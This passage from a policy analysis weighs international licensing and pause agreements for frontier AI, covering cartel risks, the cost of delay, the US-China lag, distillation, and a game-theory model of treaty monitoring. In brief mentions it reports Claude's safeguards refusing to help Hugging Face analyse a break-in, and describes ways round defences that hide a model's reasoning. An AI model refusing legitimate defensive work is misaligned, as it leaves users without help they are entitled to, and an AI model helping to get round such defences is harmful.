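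The timing of a pause also matters to rivals, because the alarming results would presumably come from the most advanced model, and its developer would be ahead when the pause began. If the pause covered weaker developers too, it would keep them behind, and their governments might suspect that the leader's institute had timed it to suit the leader. If it covered only models like the one that failed, the weaker developers could catch up until they had such a model themselves.

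Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly published the most recent proposal in two parts in the online journal Just Security in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, contends that states can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. A US-China arrangement would cover both the leading American developers and their Chinese followers.

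### Which followers each design would bind

| Design | Who needs permission | What leads to refusal or a stop | What members gain | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Companies, from their own state; the state needs a certificate | The state's oversight falls below the standard | Trade in AI products and inputs | Export markets and AI inputs |
| Chips for Peace | Companies, from their own state | A model is too dangerous even with safeguards; the state itself fails to enforce the rules | Shared benefits and access to chips | Frontier chips, cloud computing and models |
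| Plan A | Buyers of AI chips and the data centres that house them | Chips lie outside audited sites, or a model would exceed the shared ceiling | Access to AI and a share of its wealth | New AI chips |
| Conditional treaty | Nobody, until the institutes object | The institutes find the risk unacceptable | Other members stop at the same time | A part in deciding when to stop |

A rival laboratory in the leader's own country is the easiest follower to regulate. The national rules would apply to xAI or Meta as they do to OpenAI, if the threshold was low enough. But thresholds go out of date. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, as MIRI's team estimates, then after about 15 months a developer could match Unicorn's model without crossing the 10²⁶ threshold, and would not need a licence. Distillation could shorten this period. A ceiling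 on capability avoids this problem in principle, but regulators would have to measure capability, which is harder than counting chips.

Plan A would cover Chinese laboratories from the first day, because it does not start without China. The conditional treaty would bind them only if China signed. Under certification or Chips for Peace, they could stay outside and accept the penalties. Those penalties would have to take effect within about a year, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development halted.

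Losing export markets might take longer than that to change a government's mind, but losing access to new chips could matter sooner. If everyone else's compute doubled every six months, a follower that had kept pace until then would, after a year without new chips, have a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. It would keep its existing chips, though, and China makes some of its own.

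At first, Plan A would help followers catch up by publishing the leaders' research. In the simple version of Gan's model, if the follower in the worked example learned from the leader at twice the original rate, it would catch up in about 8 months instead of 12. Catching up faster does no harm while the ceiling holds, because the follower stops there too. But if the agreement broke down, the United States would have lost its lead, and its safety would depend on how quickly somebody could disable the data centres.

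Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan fails politically here. China would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but he expects Washington to find those concessions the hardest to accept. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

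## The case against an international licensing body

Many opponents of a licensing body agree that AI may become extremely powerful, and some agree that it is dangerous. They think a body with the power to stop AI development would do more harm than it prevented.

### Rules that protect the leading firms

Leading firms that help write safety rules can shape them so that rivals struggle to comply. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in October 2026, makes the fullest case for this objection. It argues that only established companies can easily afford heavy regulation, and that a slowdown would also save them money. These companies spend enormous sums on training because a competitor might otherwise overtake them. If the law slows everyone down, they can cut that spending and keep their customers.

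The article gives two American precedents. In the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high among firms with at least 50 employees. His plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration, a government agency that let industries coordinate. Earlier, railway companies had tried to form a cartel, but members kept undercutting one another with rebates. The companies then lobbied for a law requiring them to publish their rates, so that nobody could cheat unnoticed. The article compares this with Amodei's wish to let outsiders verify what each AI company does.

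The railway example also weakens a common reason for doubting that an AI cartel could form. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks technology executives are too competitive to imitate OPEC, the oil exporters' group that limits output. That may well be true of a voluntary pact, but firms that can't trust one another have the most to gain from a regulator that punishes firms that break the agreement.

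None of this requires bad faith, and The American Conservative allows that Amodei may have good intentions. It compares the supporters of regulation to "bootleggers and Baptists", who both want alcohol banned, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they profit from illegal sales. Companies can also gain influence through their expertise. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, European regulators depend so much on large companies' knowledge and infrastructure that the companies increasingly help to administer the rules. An international body would need the same knowledge.

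Developers of open-weight models have a more specific complaint. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) points out that Amodei's plan relies on someone being able to withdraw a model that goes wrong, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Leavy thinks such rules would cripple American open models when China already leads in them. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. Losing open models could also reduce safety somewhat. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about hacking, so the company used GLM, an open Chinese model.

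Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold would spare small firms, and they are right about universities and ordinary start-ups, which would never come near it. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months, and at 2025 prices those chips cost about $300 million. But a high threshold would not help a well-funded challenger like the imaginary Unicorn AI, the kind of rival the leaders have most reason to fear. If the threshold fell by two thirds a year to keep up with better algorithms, it would be below 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, only slightly above what DeepSeek-V3 used.

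*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, replies that the case for regulation holds whatever chief executives' motives are, because a few firms' internal policies should not be the only rules for such a far-reaching technology. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes all regulation because Anthropic wants some. But the railway companies did their damage through the details of a law, and their motives mattered a great deal in those details.

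O'Keefe's suggestion of leaving models without large-scale risks outside the international rules would help most developers of open models, but not those at the frontier. Supporters of a licensing body have to argue that its benefits justify excluding them.

### Telling a cartel from a safety rule

A cartel and a safety regime can both slow an industry and keep newcomers out, so neither effect shows which one a proposal would create. The two differ in where the gain comes from.

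Suppose an industry sells 100 units a month at $10 each, and each unit costs $8 to make. The firms agree to sell only 80, and the price rises to $13. Their monthly profit doubles from $200 to $400, while buyers pay more and get less. The firms would want this agreement even if the product were harmless.

A safety rule lowers a danger to people who may neither make nor buy the product, such as those who live downstream from a factory. It usually costs the firms money, so each would prefer that only the others obeyed. But a restriction can both raise firms' profits and lower the danger, so it is more useful to ask how much a proposal would do of each.

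Three tests help show whether a licensing body serves safety or protects its members. If members keep doing what they forbid others to do, their concern for safety is suspect. If they keep the extra profit that scarcity brings, they have a reason to maintain the restriction after the danger has passed. If a newcomer meets the safety standard but still cannot get a licence, the rule is protecting established developers. The tests give mixed results when applied to the main proposals.

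| Proposal | Do members stop too? | Who gets the profit from scarcity? | Can newcomers qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, above the training limits | Owners of existing models and chips | Nobody can, above the limits |
| MAGIC | National developers stop, but MAGIC continues | Member states share the benefits | States can join, but companies cannot build |
| Plan A | No, they build up to a shared ceiling | Citizens, through auctions of permits | Yes, in licensed data centres |
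| Amodei's waiting period | They wait, then continue | The companies | Yes, under the same rules |

MIRI's treaty is the strictest of these and easily passes the first test, but it does badly on the second. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so today's leaders could keep selling the best models allowed without paying to train new ones. Competition among several companies with similar models would limit this profit, and governments could tax the rest. The tax would also show how much the companies' support for a halt depended on the profit.

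Plan A does better on the second test because its auctions take much of the profit away from the companies. Amodei's proposal lets the companies keep that profit, though they also bear the cost of the wait. A waiting period would look much less like a cartel if a regulator ran it and licensed anyone who met a published standard than if the leading firms wrote the standards.

### The power to forbid

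An effective licensing body could stop advanced AI development everywhere. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a tightly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, so a temporary ban could become permanent. He also thinks the systems used to enforce it could lead towards global totalitarianism.

Bostrom describes how a ban might last without anybody deciding that it should. Officials might keep meaning to lift it but always put it off. Even officials who did not procrastinate might keep extending the ban if they were usually fairly young and healthy, because they would lose little by waiting. Competition normally ends such delays, so Bostrom worries more about "a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing". Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, who later joined OpenAI,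 told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his big concern was regulation locking the world into a suboptimal outcome.

The body might also gain power by controlling the technology. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. That project might disarm other armies and prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. The group's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that putting development into one project is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power.

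This second danger is much greater for MAGIC than for a body that licenses several developers and owns no advanced AI. Licensing several developers largely avoids this danger, but a body that gained the right to refuse licences could still choose which developer wins.

Forethought suggests giving the governments in an international project fixed, weighted votes. With one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With votes based on population, a country could gain power by increasing its population quickly, especially if it could create digital citizens. Fixed weights avoid this but may become unfair as populations change. Such rules soften the objection but don't remove it, because they restrain a powerful member only as long as it is willing to lose a vote.

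Forethought also proposes that members should have to renegotiate the arrangement after some years, as the members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once did. This would reduce the risk of permanent restrictions if they lapsed unless members renewed them, but would help very little if the old rules stayed in force while members argued. An expiry date could also be dangerous, because states would have reason to stockpile chips and better algorithms before it arrived. Bostrom warns that AI could then advance explosively once a pause ended.

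Supporters can add that rejecting the body would not keep power dispersed. Forethought thinks that an AGI built by a private company might answer only to the company's chief executive or largest shareholders. Governments already control nuclear material, and this has not led to a global dictatorship. That comparison is reassuring as long as dangerous training needs large data centres, which are easy to find, but it would be much less so if governments had to monitor home computers.

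### What delay would cost

Bostrom's main argument is that waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases or ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. Refusing surgery also carries a risk of death, and that risk accumulates over time.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when

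(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

The model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but few supporters of licensing want a permanent ban. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best delay in these models is usually less than ten years, and is longer only when the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

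His figure for daily deaths gives a rough way to judge the licensing proposals. Plan A would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in those ten years, or 7.6% of the world's population. If every death counts equally and only people alive today are considered, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 7.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is about three quarters of the risk if it would otherwise be 10%, or about a tenth if it would otherwise be 75%. A 90-day delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.2 points. All these figures overstate the harm of waiting, since even a successful superintelligence would not prevent every death from the day it arrived.

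Haggstrom, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in *Full speed ahead* and sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65. A more general reply is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis and acknowledges that counting them can justify very long delays. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

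The growth that licensing might postpone is easier to estimate, although forecasts differ widely. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scenarios for annual growth range from 2.4% to 15.4%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4% to 5%. If licensing delayed a rise in growth from 2% to 4.5% by a year, the economy would be about 2.4% smaller in every later year than without the delay. If growth would have risen to 15.4% instead, the loss would be nearly 12%.

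Growth may also come slowly regardless of the law. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that only people can do. Automating the other tasks helps little until machines can do these too, which could take decades. Jones still thinks growth might eventually exceed 5%. He finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job, which he began at the end of June 2026. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output in the United States and Britain would rise by only about 20%.

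Supporters of restrictions also point out that a halt at the frontier would leave existing AI in use. A July 2026 column in Semafor argues that current models could drive years of innovation and growth, and quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as saying, "We’re not exactly de-growthers." Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that most businesses adopt AI slowly and that few can make full use of the best models. This is a good answer to worries about growth over the next few years, but it does not answer Bostrom, because the cures he hopes for require systems that do not yet exist.

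### Countries outside the founding group

AI can be useful in almost every industry, so a country without it could fall behind in all of them. If its economy grew by 2% a year while others grew by 4.5%, it would be about a fifth smaller after ten years than if it had kept up. MIRI's draft treaty would also deny non-members new AI chips and any real say over the rules.

Governments that favour oversight share this concern. On 21 September 2026, the office of Finnish President Alexander Stubb released a statement by 20 countries and the European Union that called for common safety standards and asked states to consider a new international institution. The signatories, including Kenya and Singapore, warned that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The United States, China and India did not sign. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that when the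 UN Security Council discussed AI that month, the only speakers from the Global South were member states' representatives. The article nevertheless supports an international agency.

Leaving AI unlicensed would not give these countries a voice either. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes governments of the Global South watching from the sidelines while American companies regulate themselves with President Trump's approval. But open models give such countries some independence, and Leavy notes that many developing countries are adopting Chinese ones. A licensing body that restricted those models would take away some of that independence.

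The usual reply is to share the benefits, as in Chips for Peace. That would reduce the economic harm but not the dependence on the founders. Clear membership conditions that any state could meet would be better, especially if new members also got a vote. The middle powers could also try to write the rules themselves. PYMNTS reports a proposal that they pool money for safety research and agree on limits for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

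Forethought's solution to the concentration of power would make exclusion worse. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by all countries, partly because it thinks the United States would refuse to give up so much power. The coalition would offer outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty. An excluded government might reasonably doubt that those assurances would hold once the coalition had an overwhelming advantage.

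### If the danger is small

All the replies so far assume that licensing would prevent something terrible, but President Trump apparently doesn't believe this. In his speech to the UN on 22 September 2026, he promised not to stifle AI and compared those who raise concerns about it to people who warn about climate change. A more considered version of this view is that AI will be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", which changes the economy gradually, as earlier inventions did. Jones thinks this is possible, though he also takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

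If AI is a normal technology, a licensing body would have drawbacks and almost no benefits. Bostrom's figures would not apply, since a normal technology would not abolish ageing. But companies would still pay to comply, newcomers would face barriers, and officials would have powers over an ordinary industry and might use them for other purposes.

Other opponents expect enormous change but still reject restrictions. The economist Tyler Cowen signed a statement, discussed by the Cato Institute, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and bring great wealth and large job losses. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he thinks that slowing or nationalising AI would make the United States lose the technological arms race. McBride and Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that American leadership in innovation will improve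 safety more than new treaties will. Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, according to a summary of his interview by Rob Wiblin, but thought most proposals for governing it were premature. He has since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that he now sees some value in preparing.

To answer this objection, supporters of licensing need either evidence of the danger or a design that imposes little burden if the danger never appears. Promising a fairer body is not enough, because even a perfectly fair one would be a waste if the danger were negligible. The conditional treaty comes closest to a low-burden design, though governments would still have to pay for the safety institutes and accept their judgment.

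*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, by the security researcher Muhammad Amir and published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recommends narrower rules that would benefit each country whatever its rivals did. For example, a human would have to authorise any use of lethal force, and the major powers would set up direct lines of communication for crises that automated systems might cause. Because nobody would need permission to build anything, these rules avoid most objections to a licensing body, but they also would not stop a developer from losing control of a system during training.

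## How quickly followers close the gap

How long the leading developers could slow down on their own depends on the size of their lead and how fast the others would close it. Researchers have measured the lead many times, but they have only indirect evidence of how quickly others would catch up, because no leader has ever stopped for long.

### Measuring the lag

Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The lag on a given day is the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

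OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to beat it appeared in May 2024, by which time the lag had reached 14 months. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and no Chinese model had beaten it by mid-December, so the lag was then eight months. A lag measured this way grows every day until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. Measuring it just after a strong Chinese release therefore gives an unusually small number.

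Epoch AI's newer estimate is that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one for Chinese models, which was almost twice as long, because Epoch used a more lenient test this time. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

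The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the gap had narrowed. NDTV reports that the institute judged leading Chinese open-weight models to be level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

The measured gap also depends on what the benchmarks cover. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put it only a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to short coding problems and tasks that a model carries out by itself. On Epoch's index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In difficult mathematics, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

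Even the Epoch figure is less precise than it looks. scaling01 calculates a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's list, the bottom of that interval roughly matches GPT-5.2, which came out seven months before K3, and the top matches GPT-5.5, which came out less than three months before.

### What the lag leaves out

ChinaTalk is guessing when it adds two months for models that American companies have not yet released, but at least one such delay is documented. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company launched the model on 7 April. scaling01 also suspects that K3 looked so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models while the legal position was unclear, in which case the real gap was larger than it appeared.

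Public benchmarks can also mislead because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests, compared with private ones, understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public tests would then be nearly eight months on tests that developers cannot prepare for.

All these figures measure the raw lead, not the time a follower needs to catch up. scaling01 estimates that time by extending the trends in Epoch's index. If the overall Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch. On the separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, matching it would take just under nine months.

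That is roughly twice the raw lead. It still doesn't measure how long followers would take to catch up after a halt, because the trends come from a period when American companies kept releasing models for others to learn from.

### How much distillation wins back

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute from what they gain by distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the 16-fold American advantage in compute, which already counts the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. This advantage should give American developers a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its own R1 model.

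That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the measured lag. 80,000 Hours also says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would, but this is the same result restated, because a factor of four is two of the four doublings in 16.

The estimate is quite sensitive to the compute ratio. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at only five times China's. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, also a ratio of about five. These figures compare whole countries, while IFP compares leading laboratories. If each doubling is worth a little over three months, as IFP's figures imply, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about seven and a half months. That would nearly match the measured lag, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain.

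The laboratories' figure is probably better for predicting who builds the best model, since chips owned by a bank or a video service do not train it. But a government that wanted to catch up could move chips from other uses to training, and the lower ratio would then matter more.

If the American lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates after correcting for unreleased models, and compute alone accounts for 13 months, then distillation and all other kinds of copying together shorten the lead by only four months.

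There is little direct evidence on distillation. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines the R1 experiments, in which smaller models learned from R1's answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard mathematics test, while a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Distillation cut the compute needed several-fold on some benchmarks and more than a hundredfold on others. Ho tentatively concludes that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. IFP's estimate of a factor of four is consistent with this, though both estimates draw on the same experiments.

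The chip shortage is real. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek admits that it lacks the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers. American officials have said that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027. Anthropic, which would benefit from both measures, claims that better chip controls and an end to large-scale distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's figure of 13 months is at the low end of that range.

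### Copying on a large scale

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on getting Claude to write software by itself. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI and Google had reported similar campaigns. By September, Anthropic had found a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges in three months.

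Campaigns of this size could help followers catch up. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the gain also depends on how much compute the copying company has for training, so a company with few chips cannot make full use of even unlimited data.

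Some observers think the campaigns explain less than American companies suggest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the campaigns' impact "very mixed" and finds that DeepSeek's use of Claude was quite small. Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories also make real innovations, which American researchers recognise.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle whether a particular model was distilled from another. ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Claude Fable 5 but published no proof. Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train such a model. That is a good reply if the charge is that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but a weaker one if Moonshot used those answers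 only in the last stage of training or learned from earlier Claude models.

American companies have made their models harder to copy. They hide the models' reasoning and use automatic filters to flag attempts to extract it. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%.

Like Anthropic's estimate for its own safeguards, this figure comes from the company that built the defences. Chinese developers also have ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions.

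### The falling cost of the same capability

A follower could also catch up without copying a rival's model, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 scored somewhat higher with 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth as much, which is equivalent to a threefold reduction each year.

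MIRI's treaty team also uses a factor of three. Epoch AI has estimated about six, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a December 2025 post by a MIRI researcher, puts the factor between 16 and 60.

Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. A commenter on the MIRI researcher's post argues that its result depends on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used very large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Lower estimates usually follow the most efficient models of each period. According to Epoch's data, xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, released in February 2025, while DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier, scored slightly higher with about a ninetieth of the compute. A comparison that starts from Grok 3 would therefore count efficiency gains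 made before its release as later progress.

For a follower, though, the high estimates may sometimes be right, because others could match the leader's last model before a halt with few resources if that model was inefficient. The lower estimates are a better guide if it was efficient.

The choice greatly affects the length of a pause. Suppose that when the leader stops, the follower has equally good algorithms but a sixteenth of the compute. To match the leader's last model, it needs a combined 16-fold gain from better algorithms and more chips. The table shows how long this takes if the follower's compute stays constant, and if it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes.

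| Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up time, constant compute | Catch-up time, compute doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30 months | 13 months |
| 6 times | 19 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 60 times | 8 months | 6 months |

These times assume that algorithms keep improving as fast as before. Ho argues that the developers with the most compute have made many of the most notable discoveries, including the transformer design and the first reasoning models, partly because testing new ideas takes many chips. If those developers stopped work, algorithms would probably improve more slowly and the follower would need longer to catch up. It would also need longer if its algorithms started out worse than the leader's.

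### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training or releases between August and November 2026, while their rivals kept going. Google released its four Gemini 4 models in the last five weeks of that period. This is weak evidence that followers were taking advantage of a pause.

Google is one of the leaders, so its releases show little about how fast a developer further back can catch up. They also reflect work from before the pauses. Ho uses three months as an example of how long one training run might take, and a developer must experiment before the run and test the model afterwards. Most of the abilities of a model that appears in October therefore come from decisions made in the summer or earlier.

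The leaders also kept releasing models that followers could learn from. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and the training run it postponed was for a later model. Any effect on public releases would appear only in 2027.

Even then, the effect of the pauses might be too small to detect. The postponement was at least six weeks, while the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone corresponds to about four months of lag. Other things also changed during the same period, including the companies' defences against distillation, so nobody could confidently attribute a one-month change in Chinese models' lag to the pauses.

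### A follower with nobody to follow

No study has observed how fast a follower advances once the leader stops producing anything to learn from. All the measured lags come from years in which the leaders kept releasing models. Gan's catch-up formula depends on both how fast the follower's own research moves and how fast it learns from the leader. Many combinations of the two would produce the same lag, so neither can be worked out from the lag alone.

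A complete halt would slowly separate a follower that mostly copies the leader from one that learns nothing from it. In the worked example from Gan's model, the two are only half a month's progress apart three months into a halt. OpenAI and Moonshot have each been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so that difference would be about 0.6 points. This is much smaller than the 90% interval for K3's score, which is more than four points wide.

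After six months the difference would be a little over two points, which researchers might detect with several models and better tests. By then, however, the follower that learned nothing from the leader would have caught up. A leader that relied on public scores might not realize it had misjudged its rival until its lead was gone.

Other data could give an answer sooner, without a pause. If the new defences work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI say, Chinese developers have lost much of what they used to learn from, while American progress continues. Hiding a model's reasoning should protect its skill in mathematics better than its skill in software, where its actions remain visible. If Chinese models fell behind in mathematics but kept pace in software, that would suggest distillation had mattered a great deal. If they kept pace in both, either their developers had found a way around the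 defences or they had depended on American models less than IFP thinks.

A developer could also train the same large model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, and measure the difference. This would be expensive, but it would extend the R1 experiments to the scale that matters. American companies could let independent researchers see when their internal models reached each level, which would replace ChinaTalk's two-month guess with a measurement.

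Spending records would help show how much research a follower does itself. Ho reports that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they cannot be getting everything from American models. Researchers would still need to know how much of that work produces new ideas and how much reproduces American ones, because only new ideas would take a follower past a leader that had paused.

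Past data may still underestimate how quickly a follower can catch up once its models have begun to do research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, and CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers could lock in what they gain from each generation of American models just as AI starts to speed up AI research. A follower that had distilled a good enough research assistant before the halt would keep using it afterwards to speed up its own research.

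## Whether states gain more by joining or by cheating

The leader can pause without losing its place if the follower also agrees to stop and keeps its word. But a government can sign an agreement and secretly continue development, hoping that its rival finds out too late. Such an advance is called a breakout, and the response window is the time the other side has to respond before the advance becomes decisive. Gan calculated how long a follower would take to catch up with a leader that stops alone, and uses the same equations to work out when two countries do better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it.

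### Why both countries race when nobody checks

In Gan's game, two governments each decide at a review date whether to pause or advance. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country that is deciding.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers have no unit and are meaningful only relative to one another. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and sole strategic control at another 4. If both countries pause, they share control equally, so survival and control together are worth 3 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10%, so each gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2 for waiting, which makes 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40% and each loses 0.8 to development, which leaves 1.0. If only one advances, it gains sole control and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. It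 gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8 for development, or 3.2. The country that waited has no control, so it gets 80% of 1, minus 0.2 for waiting, or 0.6.

Suppose neither country can see what the other is doing. If one pauses, the other gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If one advances, the other gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by both pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it means that both governments could sincerely prefer a mutual pause and still break it.

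### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan then lets the two countries pay for monitoring. If one of them cheats, monitors detect it an average of *m* times a month. If monitors first detect it within the response window of *w* months, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0, as in a race. Otherwise, the cheat gets 3.2.

When findings arrive at random, the probability that none arrives in *w* months is e^(−*mw*), where e is about 2.718. A country that cheats can therefore expect, on average,

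3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)).

Monitoring deters cheating if the expected payoff from cheating is no more than the 2.5 from complying. For that, e^(−*mw*) must be at most 1.5 / 2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is therefore 0.383 / *w*, so halving the window doubles it.

The threat to restart also has to be believable, and here it is, because a country that catches its rival cheating can get 1.0 by restarting but only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

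Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring, which costs each of them 27*m* in the example, whether or not anybody cheats. The agreement raises each country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month.

An agreement is possible only if enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than the countries will pay. This requires 0.383 / *w* to be at most 0.0556, so the window, *w*, must be at least 6.9 months.

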